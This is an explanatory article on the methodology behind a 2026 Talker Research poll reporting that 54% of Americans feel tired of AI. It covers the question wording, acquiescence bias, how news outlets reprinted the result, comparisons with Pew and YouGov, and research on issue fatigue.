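# The March 2026 Talker Research survey on Americans being tired of hearing about AI

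## The survey and how it became a news story

In April 2026 the American polling company Talker Research reported that 54% of Americans were "getting tired of hearing" about artificial intelligence (AI), based on an online survey of 2,000 US adults. The company also reported that 46% of respondents believed AI was everywhere and nearly impossible to escape. Newsrooms picked up the story within days, and some reprinted it word for word. The same survey found that 69% of respondents used AI at least occasionally, and that more felt positive about it than negative. How well the 54% figure reflects American opinion depends on the question asked and who answered it, details that a headline leaves out.

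### How Talker Research ran the survey

Talker Research ran the survey online from 5 to 8 March 2026 and describes the respondents as 2,000 "general population Americans who have access to the internet". The company sponsored the survey itself, so there was no outside client with a product to promote using the results.

The respondents came from opt-in sources. *Process + methodology*, a Talker Research page that covers all its surveys, lists opt-in panels, which are pools of people who signed up to answer online surveys for a reward. Recruiters fill these panels through social media campaigns, affiliate networks and publishers. The company also uses "programmatic" recruitment, which offers people a survey while they are doing something else online, in return for a virtual reward usually related to that activity. People who finish a survey earn points with a small cash value.

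For a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a list covering nearly the whole population, and so knows each person's chance of selection. The research firm SSRS runs a national survey this way twice a month, and its *APPC Vaccine Recommendations Omnibus Methodology Report* (2026) describes one round, with 1,031 respondents. In an opt-in panel, those chances are unknown. Pew Research Center, a large US polling organisation, therefore had to give every opt-in respondent a starting weight of 1 when it compared six samples of both types.

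Pollsters commonly use quotas and weighting to make a sample resemble the population. A quota is a target number of respondents in a given category, such as an age group, which the pollster sets before or during fieldwork. After fieldwork, the pollster can weight the answers, counting some more than others so that the sample matches the population on known traits. Quinnipiac University (2026), for example, weights its national poll by region, gender, age, education and race, and then by party identification and the 2024 presidential vote.

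Talker Research does not weight its data, and it is unclear whether it set quotas for the AI survey. In its *Frequently asked questions*, the company says that "general population" surveys have no quotas, while "nationally representative" ones have quotas for age, gender and region based on census figures. It described the AI survey as "general population", but its methods page mentions quotas as a normal part of its work. The published method does not rule out an unrepresentative sample of 2,000 people.

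The last of the basic terms is the margin of error, the range within which chance in random sampling would usually move a percentage. It leaves out all other errors, such as those from a badly worded question. For a random sample of 2,000 and a result near 50%, the usual formula is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,000), or about 2.2 percentage points either way. SSRS reported 3.4 points for its smaller, weighted sample. Talker Research published no margin of error with the AI results, and that was the right choice, because the formula assumes random selection. (In its advice to clients the company is looser, and recommends 2,000 respondents partly for the "low margin of error".)

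Under its general rules, the company screens out some bad data. It drops anyone who finishes in less than a third of the median time, checks free-text answers for irrelevant material, and uses a captcha and digital fingerprinting to keep out bots and repeat entries.

### The questionnaire and the published results

Talker Research also posted its questionnaire, *Snap Poll Challenge*, online. The file name includes "03.02", which, read as an American date, is March 2, three days before fieldwork began. The questionnaire begins with questions about gender, age and state. Talker Research screened out respondents who were under 18 or outside the United States, and anyone whose stated age and year of birth disagreed by more than a year.

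The survey then has 28 numbered questions. The first seven are about AI, and the eighth is about household income. The next six are about peace of mind, including how much a respondent would pay each year never to face an unexpected medical bill. Seven more cover how 2026 was going (one lists possible events, from falling in love to a lower credit score), and the final seven are about intuition and "psychic" experiences. The last question mentions AI again, in a list of things that may have put people more or less in touch with their intuition. Because the AI questions came first, the later ones could not have influenced the answers to them.

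Talker Research published percentages for six of the seven AI questions. The seventh asked people to write in their own words how they would escape AI, and Talker Research published three quotations from the responses. The table lists the published figures alongside the answers that were not given a separate figure. The totals in the last column come from subtraction.

| Question | Published result | Answers without a published figure |
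|---|---|---|
| 1. How often people hear about AI | 46% everywhere, feels inescapable; 29% mostly on social media or at work | Does not hear about it often; actively avoids it (together about 25%) |
| 2. Feeling about AI | 40% positive; 30% neutral; 30% negative | "Very" and "somewhat", which the story merges |
| 3. Use of AI | 69% use it: 16% daily, 21% a few times a week, 12% a few times a month, 20% rarely | Never; no idea (together about 31%) |
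| 4. Whether AI has met expectations (users only) | 48% partly; 30% completely; 17% not yet, but maybe someday; 6% doubt it ever will | None |
| 5. Whether people ever feel tired of AI | 54% yes | No; unsure (together about 46%) |
| 6. How effectively people could escape AI | 41% effectively | Neither effectively nor ineffectively; ineffectively (together about 59%) |

The fourth row has a smaller base than the rest. Under the posted questionnaire's routing, people who never used AI, or didn't know whether they did, skipped the question about expectations. The 48% is therefore a share of users, or about a third of all respondents (0.48 × 0.69 ≈ 0.33). In the story it appears as "nearly half", with no mention of the restriction. The four figures add up to 101 because of rounding.

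Two other differences between the survey questions and the story matter more. The question about tiredness asked about using AI as well as hearing about it, and the 46% chose a statement about how often they hear about AI.

The company also planned to break the results down by age, gender, region, household income and ability to pay for peace of mind. The story included none of these breakdowns, so readers cannot tell, for instance, whether older or younger people made up more of the 54%.

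### The company and its business

Talker Research started in Brooklyn in 2014 as the American arm of a British research agency and media business. It traded as OnePoll US until April 2024, when it took its present name. According to a later company announcement, it belongs to a group called Talker Inc., which also includes Talker News and We are Talker, an agency that gets clients into the news.

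One of Talker Research's two main products is the PR survey, a poll made to produce a news story that earns its sponsor press coverage. The trade calls this "earned media" because the sponsor does not buy the space, as it would for an advertisement. According to the company, a client brings a subject, and staff researchers and journalists help write about 20 questions. Around 2,000 people answer, typically within a couple of days. The editorial team can then supply a "pitch guide" with a story angle, the main figures and some possible opening lines. The company promises "guaranteed coverage".

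Journalists are thus involved before anyone answers the survey. Talker Research presents this as an advantage, saying its staff know how to phrase questions so that they comply with market research standards "while still ensuring the strongest data points". The questions need not be slanted, but whoever drafts them is also thinking about how the answers will read in a story, which is a different aim from measuring opinion as exactly as possible. Talker Research's *Using research for content and storytelling* similarly advises clients to grab attention with a good headline and to produce more than one output from a set of data.

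Talker Research had no client for the AI survey and let the media use the result for free. *Republishing our data-led stories* allows anyone in the media to reprint a story whole, take paragraphs or single figures from it, or rewrite it. They can do this on any platform, indefinitely, and with their own advertisements around the story. In return, the company asks them to credit it and any sponsor. Its stated goal is "helping to drive engagement" with interesting text, graphics and video.

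That explains the benefit to newsrooms better than the benefit to the company. It is easy to infer a commercial reason for the company. A firm that promises clients coverage needs editors who are used to running its material, and free stories on popular subjects keep up the habit. Each reprint also puts the company's name in front of possible customers. The cost is modest when one round of fieldwork covers AI, peace of mind, the year so far and intuition, enough for at least four stories.

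Talker Research also has a newer motive. In *Boost campaigns with research-led insights*, it sells surveys as a way to become visible in AI search, on the theory that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini favour brands with independent press coverage of their original research. Because the company earns part of its income by getting brands into AI answers, it has a reason to want its story about Americans being tired of AI widely copied, though no obvious reason to exaggerate the tiredness. Talker Research states that people, not AI, create all its stories, and that it uses AI tools only for background tasks such as analysis.

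### Publication in April 2026

Scripps News, a national news service, ran the story five weeks after fieldwork ended. In *More than half of Americans are 'getting tired of hearing' about AI* (2026), the news aggregator Ground News dates that version to Sunday 12 April and credits Scripps News with breaking the story.

Scripps News' *More than half of Americans are 'getting tired of hearing' about AI* reprints Talker Research's story almost word for word. All sixteen paragraphs before the note on method appear in the same order. They include the three quotations from respondents, as well as a passage from a 2025 Forbes article on workers overwhelmed by AI and a software engineer, Siddhant Khare's, advice on avoiding exhaustion, neither of which is related to the survey. Scripps News wrote a new headline, turned a sentence from the body into a subheading, and added links to two other stories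 about AI. It kept the dates, sample and sponsor from the note on method but cut the two sentences that directed readers to the questionnaire and Talker Research's methods page.

Talker Research headlined its story "AI burnout looms over more than half of Americans", although no question in the survey mentions burnout. Scripps News improved the headline by using a milder phrase about getting tired of hearing about AI, which is closer to what people answered. But it kept the claim that AI use and fatigue are both "on the rise". A single survey cannot show a rise, and the story gives no earlier figure for either.

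Scripps News also tells its readers that it "has partnered with Talker Research", and the two published joint polls both before and after the AI story. *High interest in State Of The Union amid economic worries* (Rafferty, 2026) reported one in February, and *43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026) reported another, on political advertising, in October. The story's appearance on a national news site is therefore weak evidence that an independent editor had checked the survey and found it sound.

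Columbia Gorge News, a local newspaper in the Pacific Northwest, printed the whole story under Talker's own headline, with the byline "By Talker", and kept the references to the questionnaire and the methods. It may have got the text through a content exchange, a service that news sites use to share articles. A local paper got a story about a different Talker survey that way in June. The page data for its copy of Talker News' *What's making 4 in 5 Americans doubt AI?* (2026) list the TownNews Content Exchange as the source and Talker's own news site as the original. Both copies carry the same date. Such exchanges probably help Talker keep its promise of coverage.

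For the Orlando radio station WDBO, Lee (2026) shortened the story to five paragraphs in *AI burnout looms over more than half of Americans*. The article kept the main percentages but left out the survey's dates, its sponsor and the name of Talker Research, even though credit is the only thing the company asks for. Lee also wrote, directly after a survey result, that workplace pressures and technological complexity contribute to AI fatigue. This was a Forbes columnist's opinion, but the article doesn't mention Forbes, so it reads like another survey finding.

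Idaho Business Review's *Majority of Americans tired of hearing about AI despite widespread use* (2026), published on 14 April, departed furthest from the survey. It added figures on enrolment at vocational colleges and a Harvard Kennedy School poll in which 59% of about 2,000 people aged 18 to 29 saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. Its opening says Americans are weary of hearing about "the necessity and benefits" of AI, but the survey had no question about this. The wording of one result also changed slightly at each step. The option in the posted questionnaire reads "I mostly see it on social media or at work." Talker Research reported that 29% see AI "mostly being pushed on them" by social media or work. The Idaho version said the 29% "felt" that AI was being pushed on them, a complaint that the original option does not contain.

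None of these four outlets quoted anyone whom Talker Research had not already quoted, so they amount to one source. None told readers in its own text that the respondents were paid volunteers from online panels. Talker Research (2026) also followed its own advice about multiple outputs by issuing a second version of the story, with nearly identical text, that led with the 69% who use AI and put the tiredness second. The same answers could equally support a headline about AI going mainstream or one about burnout.

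### The Transparency Initiative

In its note on method, Talker Research refers readers to the Transparency Initiative of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for US pollsters. The company announced its membership on 9 December 2025, three months before the AI survey.

Members of AAPOR's Transparency Initiative promise to disclose how they work. With every public result, a member must name the sponsor and the pollster and give the exact wording of the questions, the survey dates, the population, the number of respondents and how it found them. It must also state whether it paid respondents, whether it weighted the data and how it checked data quality. For an opt-in sample, it may report a measure of precision only if it fully describes the statistical model behind it. If asked, it must provide further details within 30 days.

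To join, an organisation signs an agreement and submits two of its survey reports, which two committee members review over about a month. If the reports fall short, the organisation can correct and resubmit them. There is no fee. AAPOR asks for recent reports again every two years.

AAPOR examines only whether members disclose their methods. It "makes no judgment about the approach, quality or rigor" of those methods, so a pollster with a poor sample can belong as long as it describes the sample honestly. Talker Research overstates what its membership means. It wrote in its announcement that membership reinforces its promise of "the highest methodological standards", and it lists the initiative under the heading "Accredited" in its *About us*.

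The company nevertheless deserves credit for posting its complete questionnaire online. It runs to about ten pages, including the routing instructions and the 21 questions on other subjects.

Talker Research states on its methods page that its samples are not probability samples, that it does not weight the data, and that the results may not hold for people without internet access. It offers the data set to journalists who ask. Neither the story nor the methods page names the panel suppliers or gives the number of respondents from panels and from programmatic recruitment, though both items are on AAPOR's list.

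Many companies that conduct polls for publicity could disclose less and still get news coverage. Talker Research posted its questions, so anyone can compare the 54% figure with the wording respondents saw, although the Scripps News and WDBO stories did not link to the questions.

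## What a "yes" to feeling tired of AI means

The 54% comes from the fifth question in Talker Research's posted questionnaire: "Do you ever feel tired of hearing about AI or using AI?" Respondents could answer yes, no or unsure. The questionnaire does not contain the phrase "getting tired of hearing", although Talker Research's story puts it in quotation marks, as if respondents had said or agreed to it.

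Respondents may have seen a slightly different question from the one in the posted file. The file's name includes "R1", probably for a first revision, and its text still has small errors, such as a missing space in question 4. The company could have changed the wording in the three days between the file's date and the start of fieldwork. But the published results closely match the file's answer options, so the posted wording is the best guide to what respondents were asked.

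### "Or", "ever" and "getting"

The word "or" makes this a double-barrelled question, which asks about two things but allows only one answer. People mostly hear about AI without choosing to, through news, advertisements and conversation, whereas they mostly use it by choice or because an employer expects it. A yes can refer to either or to both. If everyone answered literally, 54% are tired of at least one of the two, and the share tired of hearing about AI could be much lower. Suppose 20% were tired of using AI. The share tired of hearing about it could then be anywhere from 34% to 54%, depending on how many people were tired of both.

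The survey's figures on AI use show that this is a practical problem. Even if everyone in the roughly 31% who never used AI, or had no idea whether they did, said yes to question 5, about 23 of the 54 percentage points would still have come from people who use AI, any of whom may have had their own use in mind. Talker Research already has the data to compare the yes answers of users and non-users, but its story does not include that comparison.

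Because the question used the word "ever", a person who was irritated by one AI headline in January could truthfully say yes, and so could a person who feels exhausted by the subject every day. Talker Research used a better format in Question 13 of the same survey, which covered how many days a month people feel stressed, relaxed, financially anxious or financially secure, with seven options from less than once a month to all 30 days. A similar question about AI would have separated passing irritation from a regular feeling.

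The company added the word "getting", which, like the story's claim that fatigue is "on the rise", implies a change that one survey cannot show. Someone who is tired of AI today may have been just as tired of it in 2023. To measure change, a pollster needs to repeat the question with the same wording and in a similar place in the questionnaire, as Pew Research Center explains in its guidance on writing questions. Talker Research could at least have asked people to compare their feelings now with the past, as it did for peace of mind in question 9 ("Compared to five years ago..."), though their answers would depend on memory.

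The questionnaire's own wording suggests a fairer summary. Questions 6 and 7, on escaping AI, both begin "If you were to ever feel tired of AI", a phrase that doesn't mention hearing about AI or using it. The headline could have been "54% sometimes feel tired of AI", which is close to what people answered.

### Four people who would answer yes

Four hypothetical people take the survey. The first is a retiree who has never used a chatbot and is bored of AI stories on the evening news. The second is a programmer who enjoys reading about AI but is worn out from spending his afternoons checking AI-written code. The third is an enthusiast who happily uses AI every day, except for one week in February when she wanted nothing to do with it. The fourth strongly opposes AI and is sick of seeing advertisements for it.

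All four would say yes to question 5. "Getting tired of hearing about AI" describes the retiree well, but not the programmer, who would gladly hear more. The enthusiast was no longer tired of it by the following Monday. The opponent is tired of hearing about AI, but he may have been just as tired of it two years ago, and his main objection is to the technology itself.

These people would also want different things. The retiree would like fewer news stories, the programmer would like more reliable tools, and the enthusiast needs nothing. A news editor or software company responding to the survey would have to know which kind of person is common among the 54%, and the published result doesn't show that.

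### Experiments on double-barrelled questions

Survey designers generally treat double-barrelled questions as a basic mistake, but there is less experimental evidence for this than their confidence suggests. Menold (2020), in *Double Barreled Questions*, ran two randomised experiments in which some people answered a double-barrelled question and others answered only one half of it. The average answers differed between versions, and at least one of the single versions gave a more valid measure. Menold concluded that people may answer one half and ignore the other.

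Response times give mixed support for that idea. Bassili and Scott (1996), in *Response Latency as a Signal to Question Problems in Survey Research*, found that people took longer to answer double-barrelled questions than repaired versions, as expected if they were struggling with both parts. In Menold's experiments, people answered double-barrelled questions about as quickly as repaired ones, or faster, which fits better with people answering only one part.

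If some respondents did this with question 5, the 54% figure could be either too high or too low as an estimate of the share who are tired of hearing about AI. A person who thought only about using AI might have said no despite being tired of hearing about it, so 54% would not be a firm upper limit.

The best evidence for a more relaxed view comes from *Don't Keep It Too Simple*, an experiment with 2,234 people in the United States and Britain. Half completed a standard 60-item personality questionnaire, and the rest completed a simplified version in which the researchers had cut 29 items down to a single idea and put another 26 into plainer language. The simplified version was about as reliable as the original (an average of 0.85 against 0.86, where 1 is perfect), and its items fitted the intended personality traits slightly less well. Results were similar among people with less education,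 whom the simpler wording should have helped most.

That result applies only partly to question 5. The paired ideas in the personality items were usually close in meaning, as in "cold and uncaring", where it hardly matters which word a person answers. Hearing about AI and using it are much less alike. The personality test also combined 12 items for each trait, so a flaw in one had little effect on the total, whereas the 54% depends on a single question. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the items measured the right traits. But average agreement did shift on 25 of the 60 items when the wording changed, and that kind of shift matters when the result is a headline percentage.

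Other experiments haven't settled the matter. *Towards greater validity in Schwartz's portrait values indicator using experimental research* (2016) compared combined and split versions of a 21-item questionnaire about personal values, with 52 students in Austria and 61 in South Africa. Statistical tests somewhat favoured the split version, but the study's other checks favoured neither. Double-barrelled questions probably do more harm when their two halves are quite different, as they are in question 5.

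### Acquiescence and the effect of earlier questions

Even a question about a single thing can draw too many yeses, because some respondents tend to say yes or agree whatever they are asked. This tendency is called acquiescence. Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023, corrected in 2025), measured it by writing two opposite versions of 53 questions and giving each respondent one version at random. For example, some people judged the claim that Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump, and others judged the claim that he did not. Without acquiescence, the share who believed in the endorsement should have been about the same in both groups.

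For all but one of the 53 questions, belief was higher when agreeing meant endorsing the original claim. Some gaps were enormous. When Hill and Roberts asked whether the FBI director had alerted Congress to new Hillary Clinton emails in October 2016, 64% endorsed the claim in its original form and only 22% did so in the reversed form. (The later correction concerned 14 respondents with a miscoded level of education, and it did not affect this main finding.)

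The size of the problem depends heavily on where the respondents come from. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 2,193 people from Lucid, the online platform that supplied one of the original samples, and 3,036 from a panel with better response quality. The average gap between the two versions was about 12 percentage points on Lucid and 5 on the better panel. Attention checks, which catch people who aren't reading properly, did not fully solve the problem. Talker Research doesn't name its panel suppliers, so outsiders can't judge which group its respondents resemble.

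Hill and Roberts assume that acquiescence pushes the two versions equally far in opposite directions, so the yes-friendly version overstates the true figure by half the gap. By this rough calculation, a 5-point gap would lower question 5's 54% to 51.5%, and a 12-point gap would lower it to 48%. Scripps News's "more than half" would still be accurate at 51.5%, but not at 48%.

The true effect on question 5 may well be smaller, because acquiescence seems to be worst when people don't know the answer, and most people know more about their own tiredness than about the FBI's letters to Congress. But the "unsure" option isn't a reliable safeguard, because on the better panel in the 2025 experiment, the wording had its largest effect when people could answer "not sure".

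Earlier questions can also change the answers to later ones. Pew Research Center's *Question Order* describes an October 2003 poll in which 45% of respondents favoured legal agreements giving gay and lesbian couples the same rights as married couples when asked right after a question about gay marriage, compared with 37% otherwise. Pew calls this a contrast effect, because the first question made the second proposal look moderate by comparison. In other cases an earlier question makes answers more alike, which is called assimilation.

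Before respondents reached question 5, the survey had already offered them a complaint about AI as the first answer to question 1: "It's everywhere — it feels like I can never escape it." The questionnaire includes instructions to shuffle the answers to several later questions but not to this one, so everyone probably saw the complaint first. Reading a statement in a survey can have a lasting effect. *Do Survey Questions Spread Conspiracy Beliefs* (2023), an experiment that questioned the same people more than once, found that a standard question about a conspiracy theory made them significantly more likely to endorse the theory later.

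The comparison is loose, because a conspiracy theory is a claim about the world and tiredness is a feeling. Still, someone who has just chosen "I can never escape it" may find it natural to say yes to being tired. Questions 2 to 4 could have had the opposite effect on some people, since a respondent who has just called AI positive and said that it met expectations may be reluctant to complain about it. The first effect seems stronger, but Talker Research cannot measure either because everyone answered the questions in the same order.

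### Why the answer still counts for something

A loosely worded question can detect a real and common feeling, because people rarely take everyday questions literally. If respondents had read "ever" strictly, far more than 54% should have said yes, since few people can have lived through several years of AI news without once getting bored of it. About 46% answered no or unsure, so many respondents probably understood the question as "do you sometimes get tired of this?", which is closer to the published claim than the literal wording is.

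The "or" also matters less if people experience AI as one subject that turns up in the news, at work and on their phones. About 1,080 of the 2,000 respondents said yes, and acquiescence could not plausibly account for nearly all of them. It is safe to conclude that around half of these respondents sometimes feel tired of AI in some way. The data do not support the more specific claim that a majority are tired of hearing about it, because people may have meant different things by "yes" and only 54% said it.

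### YouGov's list of feelings

A poll taken just over three weeks later offers a rough comparison. Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, the research company YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult US citizens to select all the words that described their feelings about advances in AI. The most common choice was "cautious" (54%), followed by "concerned" (47%), "sceptical" (38%), "curious" (31%), "hopeful" and "scared" (23% each), "impressed" (21%) and "excited" (16%). The words closest to tiredness, "overwhelmed" (14%) and "indifferent" (11%), came last.

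The two surveys asked different questions, so the fourfold gap between their figures does not show that Talker Research's is too high. YouGov's list did not include "tired" or "bored". The nearest words were "overwhelmed", which means having more than one can cope with, and "indifferent", which means not caring. The bored retiree might choose neither and pick "sceptical" instead. YouGov also asked how people feel now about advances in AI, not whether they ever feel tired of hearing about it or using it.

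The format matters too, because people select fewer items from a list than they endorse when asked yes or no about each one. Pew Research Center (2019) compared the two formats in a randomised experiment with 4,581 US adults. MeasuringU's *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats* puts the difference in that experiment at 7.3 percentage points, and reports differences from almost zero to 24 points in other studies.

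YouGov has found the same pattern in its own polls. In a 2023 experiment, it showed half of its respondents a list of 12 drinks and asked the other half about each drink separately. Among those asked separately, 84% said they had tried wine, compared with 74% of those who saw the list. Everyone has drunk water, so the researchers could use it to check which format was more accurate. Only 93% of those who saw the list said they had drunk it, compared with 99% of those asked separately, so some people evidently skipped items that applied to them. The gap also appeared on a more personal subject, with 24% saying they had ever had clinical depression when asked separately and 17% when given a list.

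Format alone is unlikely to explain the 40-point difference between "tired" and "overwhelmed". Even the largest effect on MeasuringU's list, 24 points, would raise YouGov's 14% only to 38%. Most of the remainder probably comes from the use of "tired" rather than "overwhelmed" and from the word "ever". The YouGov result is therefore some evidence against reading the 54% to mean that more than half of Americans find AI too much to cope with. It has little bearing on how many are mildly tired of the subject.

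### A survey that would separate the meanings

Talker Research could settle much of this with a split sample, in which a computer randomly assigns each respondent one of several versions of a question. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference between the groups to the wording if it is larger than chance would produce. The method also works on an opt-in panel, because it requires random assignment within the sample, not random selection from the population. Pollsters use it routinely. Pew Research Center, for instance, asked two groups whether every state should keep two senators, but first told one group how much the population differences between states had grown. The added information changed the answers only modestly.

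With 2,000 respondents, five versions of question 5 would go to 400 people each.

| Group | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | Do you ever feel tired of hearing about AI or using AI? | Yes; no; unsure |
| B | Do you ever feel tired of hearing about AI? | Yes; no; unsure |
| C | Do you ever feel tired of using AI? | Yes; no; unsure; I don't use AI |
| D | In the past month, how often did you feel tired of hearing about AI? | Never; once or twice; about once a week; most days; unsure |
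| E | In the past month, how often did you feel tired of using AI? | As for D, plus "I don't use AI" |

Comparing A with B would show how much the 54% falls without the words "or using AI". Adding C would give an estimate of how many people are tired of both hearing about AI and using it. If 45% said yes in group B, 25% in group C and 54% in group A, the overlap would be 45 + 25 − 54 = 16%. If B came out clearly higher than A, that would suggest that some people in group A had ignored half the question, because anyone tired of hearing about AI should also say yes to group A's question.

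The questions for groups D and E replace "ever" with a frequency. If half of group B said yes but only one in ten of group D chose "most days", most of the tiredness would be occasional. Offering frequencies instead of a plain yes also leaves less room for acquiescence. Researchers call these answers construct-specific options because they name the thing being measured. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (2005) notes that decades of findings on acquiescence seem to favour such options, but that few researchers had tested whether they give better answers.

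With groups of 400 and results near 50%, chance alone could produce a difference of about 7 points between two groups (1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 / 400)), so the survey would detect large wording effects and miss small ones. Asking a random half of each group the question before question 1 would test the influence of "I can never escape it", but would make the groups even smaller.

A pollster who wanted something simpler could ask one question about hearing about AI and another about using it, and let non-users skip the second. This would add little time. In *Time to Complete a Decomposed Versus a Condensed Survey Question*, Sinibaldi (2026) gave 2,000 parents either one combined question about school meals or a two-part version. The two-part version was faster on average (11.8 seconds versus 12.8), mainly because half the parents who got it could skip the second part. For parents who had to answer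 both parts, splitting the question added about a second and a half.

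## Being tired of a subject in the news

Some of the people who said yes to Talker Research were probably tired of hearing about AI, like the retiree who is bored of AI stories on the evening news. Communication researchers call this issue fatigue, meaning weariness with one subject after long or repeated exposure to news and talk about it. They have studied it mainly with political subjects, such as the euro crisis, Brexit and Covid-19. Their work helps show whether 54% is high, and whether people tire of a subject simply because they hear a lot about it.

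### How researchers define and measure issue fatigue

Kuhlmann, Schumann and Wolling named the phenomenon in a German paper, *„Ich will davon nichts mehr sehen und hören!“* (2014), whose title means "I don't want to see or hear any more of that!" In the summer of 2011 their students interviewed 13 people about television news, and all 13 could immediately name a subject they were tired of. Several mentioned the Fukushima nuclear disaster, the euro crisis or the plagiarism scandal over a minister's doctoral thesis. A 75-year-old man complained that the reports from Fukushima kept showing the same pictures. Others found the coverage sensational or manipulative, or thought the subject had little to do with their lives.

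Julia Metag and Dorothee Arlt developed a scale to measure it in another German paper, *Das Konstrukt Themenverdrossenheit und seine Messung* (2016). In *Examining Avoidance of Ongoing Political Issues in the News* (2021), Gwendolin Gurr and Metag divide issue fatigue into three parts: people lose the motivation to think about the subject, feel annoyed or angry about it, and feel they get too much information about it. Respondents rate nine statements, taken from earlier research, on a scale from 1 ("I totally disagree") to 5 ("I totally agree"), and the average is their score. One statement is "This issue gets on my nerves." Agreeing with three of the others, including "I follow this issue with attention", lowers the score.

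A score of this kind measures how tired people are, which a yes-or-no question can't do. When Gurr and Metag surveyed people in Switzerland about Brexit in the spring of 2019, when coverage was heavy, the average score was 2.71, a little below the midpoint of 3. If a pollster had asked the same people whether they ever felt tired of Brexit, a majority might well have said yes.

*When News Topics Annoy* (Schumann, 2022) defines issue fatigue more strictly, as being annoyed by a subject and no longer wanting to see or hear anything about it. Talker Research's question requires neither, so the share of people with issue fatigue by this definition is very probably below 54%.

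### How it differs from news fatigue, overload and lack of interest

General news fatigue is tiredness with the news as a whole, whereas a person with issue fatigue may skip every story about AI and still enjoy the rest of the paper. Information overload, which means getting more information than one can process, is one part of issue fatigue but can also occur without it. A doctor in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic might have had far too much to read and still wanted to know more. The bored retiree has nearly the opposite problem, because he learns too little from the AI stories he sees.

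Lack of interest is harder to separate from issue fatigue. In principle, fatigue develops after a period of attention, so people who never cared about AI wouldn't have it. Kuhlmann and colleagues found some support for this in a survey of 366 people in August 2012. People who could name a subject they were sick of were more likely than those who couldn't to have a middling interest in politics (38% against 21%) and less likely to have little interest (21% against 30%).

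The nine-statement scale doesn't fully solve this problem. Someone who has never cared about Brexit would give the three reversed statements the answers that indicate the most fatigue, because he doesn't follow the issue. Even if he felt no annoyance or overload, his score would be (3 × 5 + 6 × 1) / 9 = 2.33, not far below the Swiss average. Indifference can therefore look like fatigue in a single survey. Surveying the same people several times helps, because the score should rise for someone who is growing tired but stay steady for someone who was never interested.

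The same caution applies to figures on how closely people follow the news. Pew Research Center's *Americans are following the news less closely than they used to* reports that 36% of US adults followed the news all or most of the time in August 2025, down from 51% in 2016. Fatigue may explain part of that fall, but so may lower trust in news organisations and the move to other platforms, both of which Pew mentions.

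### What people do when they are tired of a subject

The best evidence on behaviour comes from the Swiss survey. Gurr and Metag questioned people up to three times between April and June 2019 and analysed answers from 796 of them. They compared each person's answers over time, so stable traits such as education or temperament could not explain the results.

When people's fatigue rose by one point, their tendency to skip Brexit stories rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Their tendency to stop partway through a story, or to let their attention wander, rose by 0.21 points. Fatigue predicted both kinds of avoidance better than interest in Brexit did. But the effects were modest, and fatigue, interest and the other changing factors in the analysis together explained less than 5% of the changes in how often a person skipped stories. The true effect may be larger, because people who left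 the survey after the first round were more fatigued than those who stayed.

Fatigue had no clear effect on whether people avoided talking about Brexit. Gurr and Metag suggest that some may have used conversation to complain about it. In Schumann's survey of 481 people in Germany, Mexico and Pakistan, one group reacted mainly with emotion and tended to post about their fatigue on social media. Another group, which reacted more with thoughts such as suspicion of the coverage, looked for information outside the mainstream news. Both groups avoided further stories about the subject in traditional media.

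If people respond to AI news as they did to Brexit news, those who are tired of it will scroll past more articles about AI but keep discussing it with friends. Researchers in this field worry that avoidance leaves citizens badly informed. This is plausible but uncertain, because the Swiss survey measured avoidance and not learning. People who turn to other sources could end up knowing more about AI or believing more false claims about it. Whether they also stop caring about AI policy is a separate question.

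### Whether 54% is high

Pew Research Center has the most useful U.S. figures to compare with this percentage. Its surveys use a panel that it recruits by random sampling. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,560 adults in December 2025 about being worn out by the news in general. *Chronic Fatigue* (2020), an article in the mattress trade magazine BedTimes, reports Pew's result for an older version of that question from a survey of more than 12,000 adults. Pew's *More than half of Americans are following election news closely* (2024) and *Americans' Views of 2024 Election News* (2024) provide the figures on election coverage.

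| Subject | Choices | Date | Worn out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All news | Worn out by the amount of news; like the amount | Reported in February 2020 | 66% |
| All news | Worn out by the amount of news; not worn out; not sure | 8–14 December 2025 | 52% |
| Presidential election | Worn out by so much coverage; like seeing a lot of it | June and July 2016 | 59% |
| Presidential election | As above | October 2020 | 61% |
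| Presidential election | As above | 8–14 April 2024 | 62% |
| Presidential election | As above | 16–22 September 2024 | 59% |

The December 2025 result is the closest match, because it comes from the same country three months before Talker Research's survey. The figures are almost equal, but Talker Research's question was easier to say yes to. It included the words "ever" and "or using AI", while Pew asked people to choose between being worn out and not being worn out "these days". "Worn out" is also stronger than "tired". If the questions had matched, fewer Americans would probably have said they were worn out by AI than by the news.

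On the other hand, the news includes wars, elections, crime and AI, so people have many more reasons to be worn out by it than by one subject. It would have been remarkable if 54% had said they were worn out by AI alone, on a question as strict as Pew's.

Election coverage is a fairer comparison in that it is a single subject, and it scored higher than AI every time. The wording probably raised those figures, though, because people who weren't worn out by the campaign coverage but didn't like seeing a lot of it either had to choose one answer or skip the question. The older question about all news had the same flaw, so the fall from 66% to 52% does not show that Americans have recovered from news fatigue. In December 2025, 14% said they were not sure. Without them, 60% were worn out (52 / (52 + 34)), which would account for slightly more than half of the apparent fall.

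Pew also used the word "ever" in a question about behaviour in the December 2025 survey. It found that 60% of adults had at some time reduced the amount of news they got, and 67% had stopped getting news from a particular source. More people reported cutting down on news than reported ever being tired of AI, even though cutting down takes more effort than feeling tired. But they have had many more years to do it, since few people saw much AI news before 2023.

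Figures from other countries are less suitable. In the German survey of 2012, 51% named a subject from the past few months that they wanted to hear no more about, and another 9% could name one from the past few years. That looks much like 54%, but it covers any subject at all. The most common answer, the euro crisis, came from 43 of the 366 respondents, or about 12%. This doesn't mean that Americans are four or five times as tired of AI as Germans were of the euro crisis, because the Germans had to think of a subject themselves. Many more would surely have said yes if the researchers had suggested the euro crisis to them. (The sample was also small, and students found the respondents.)

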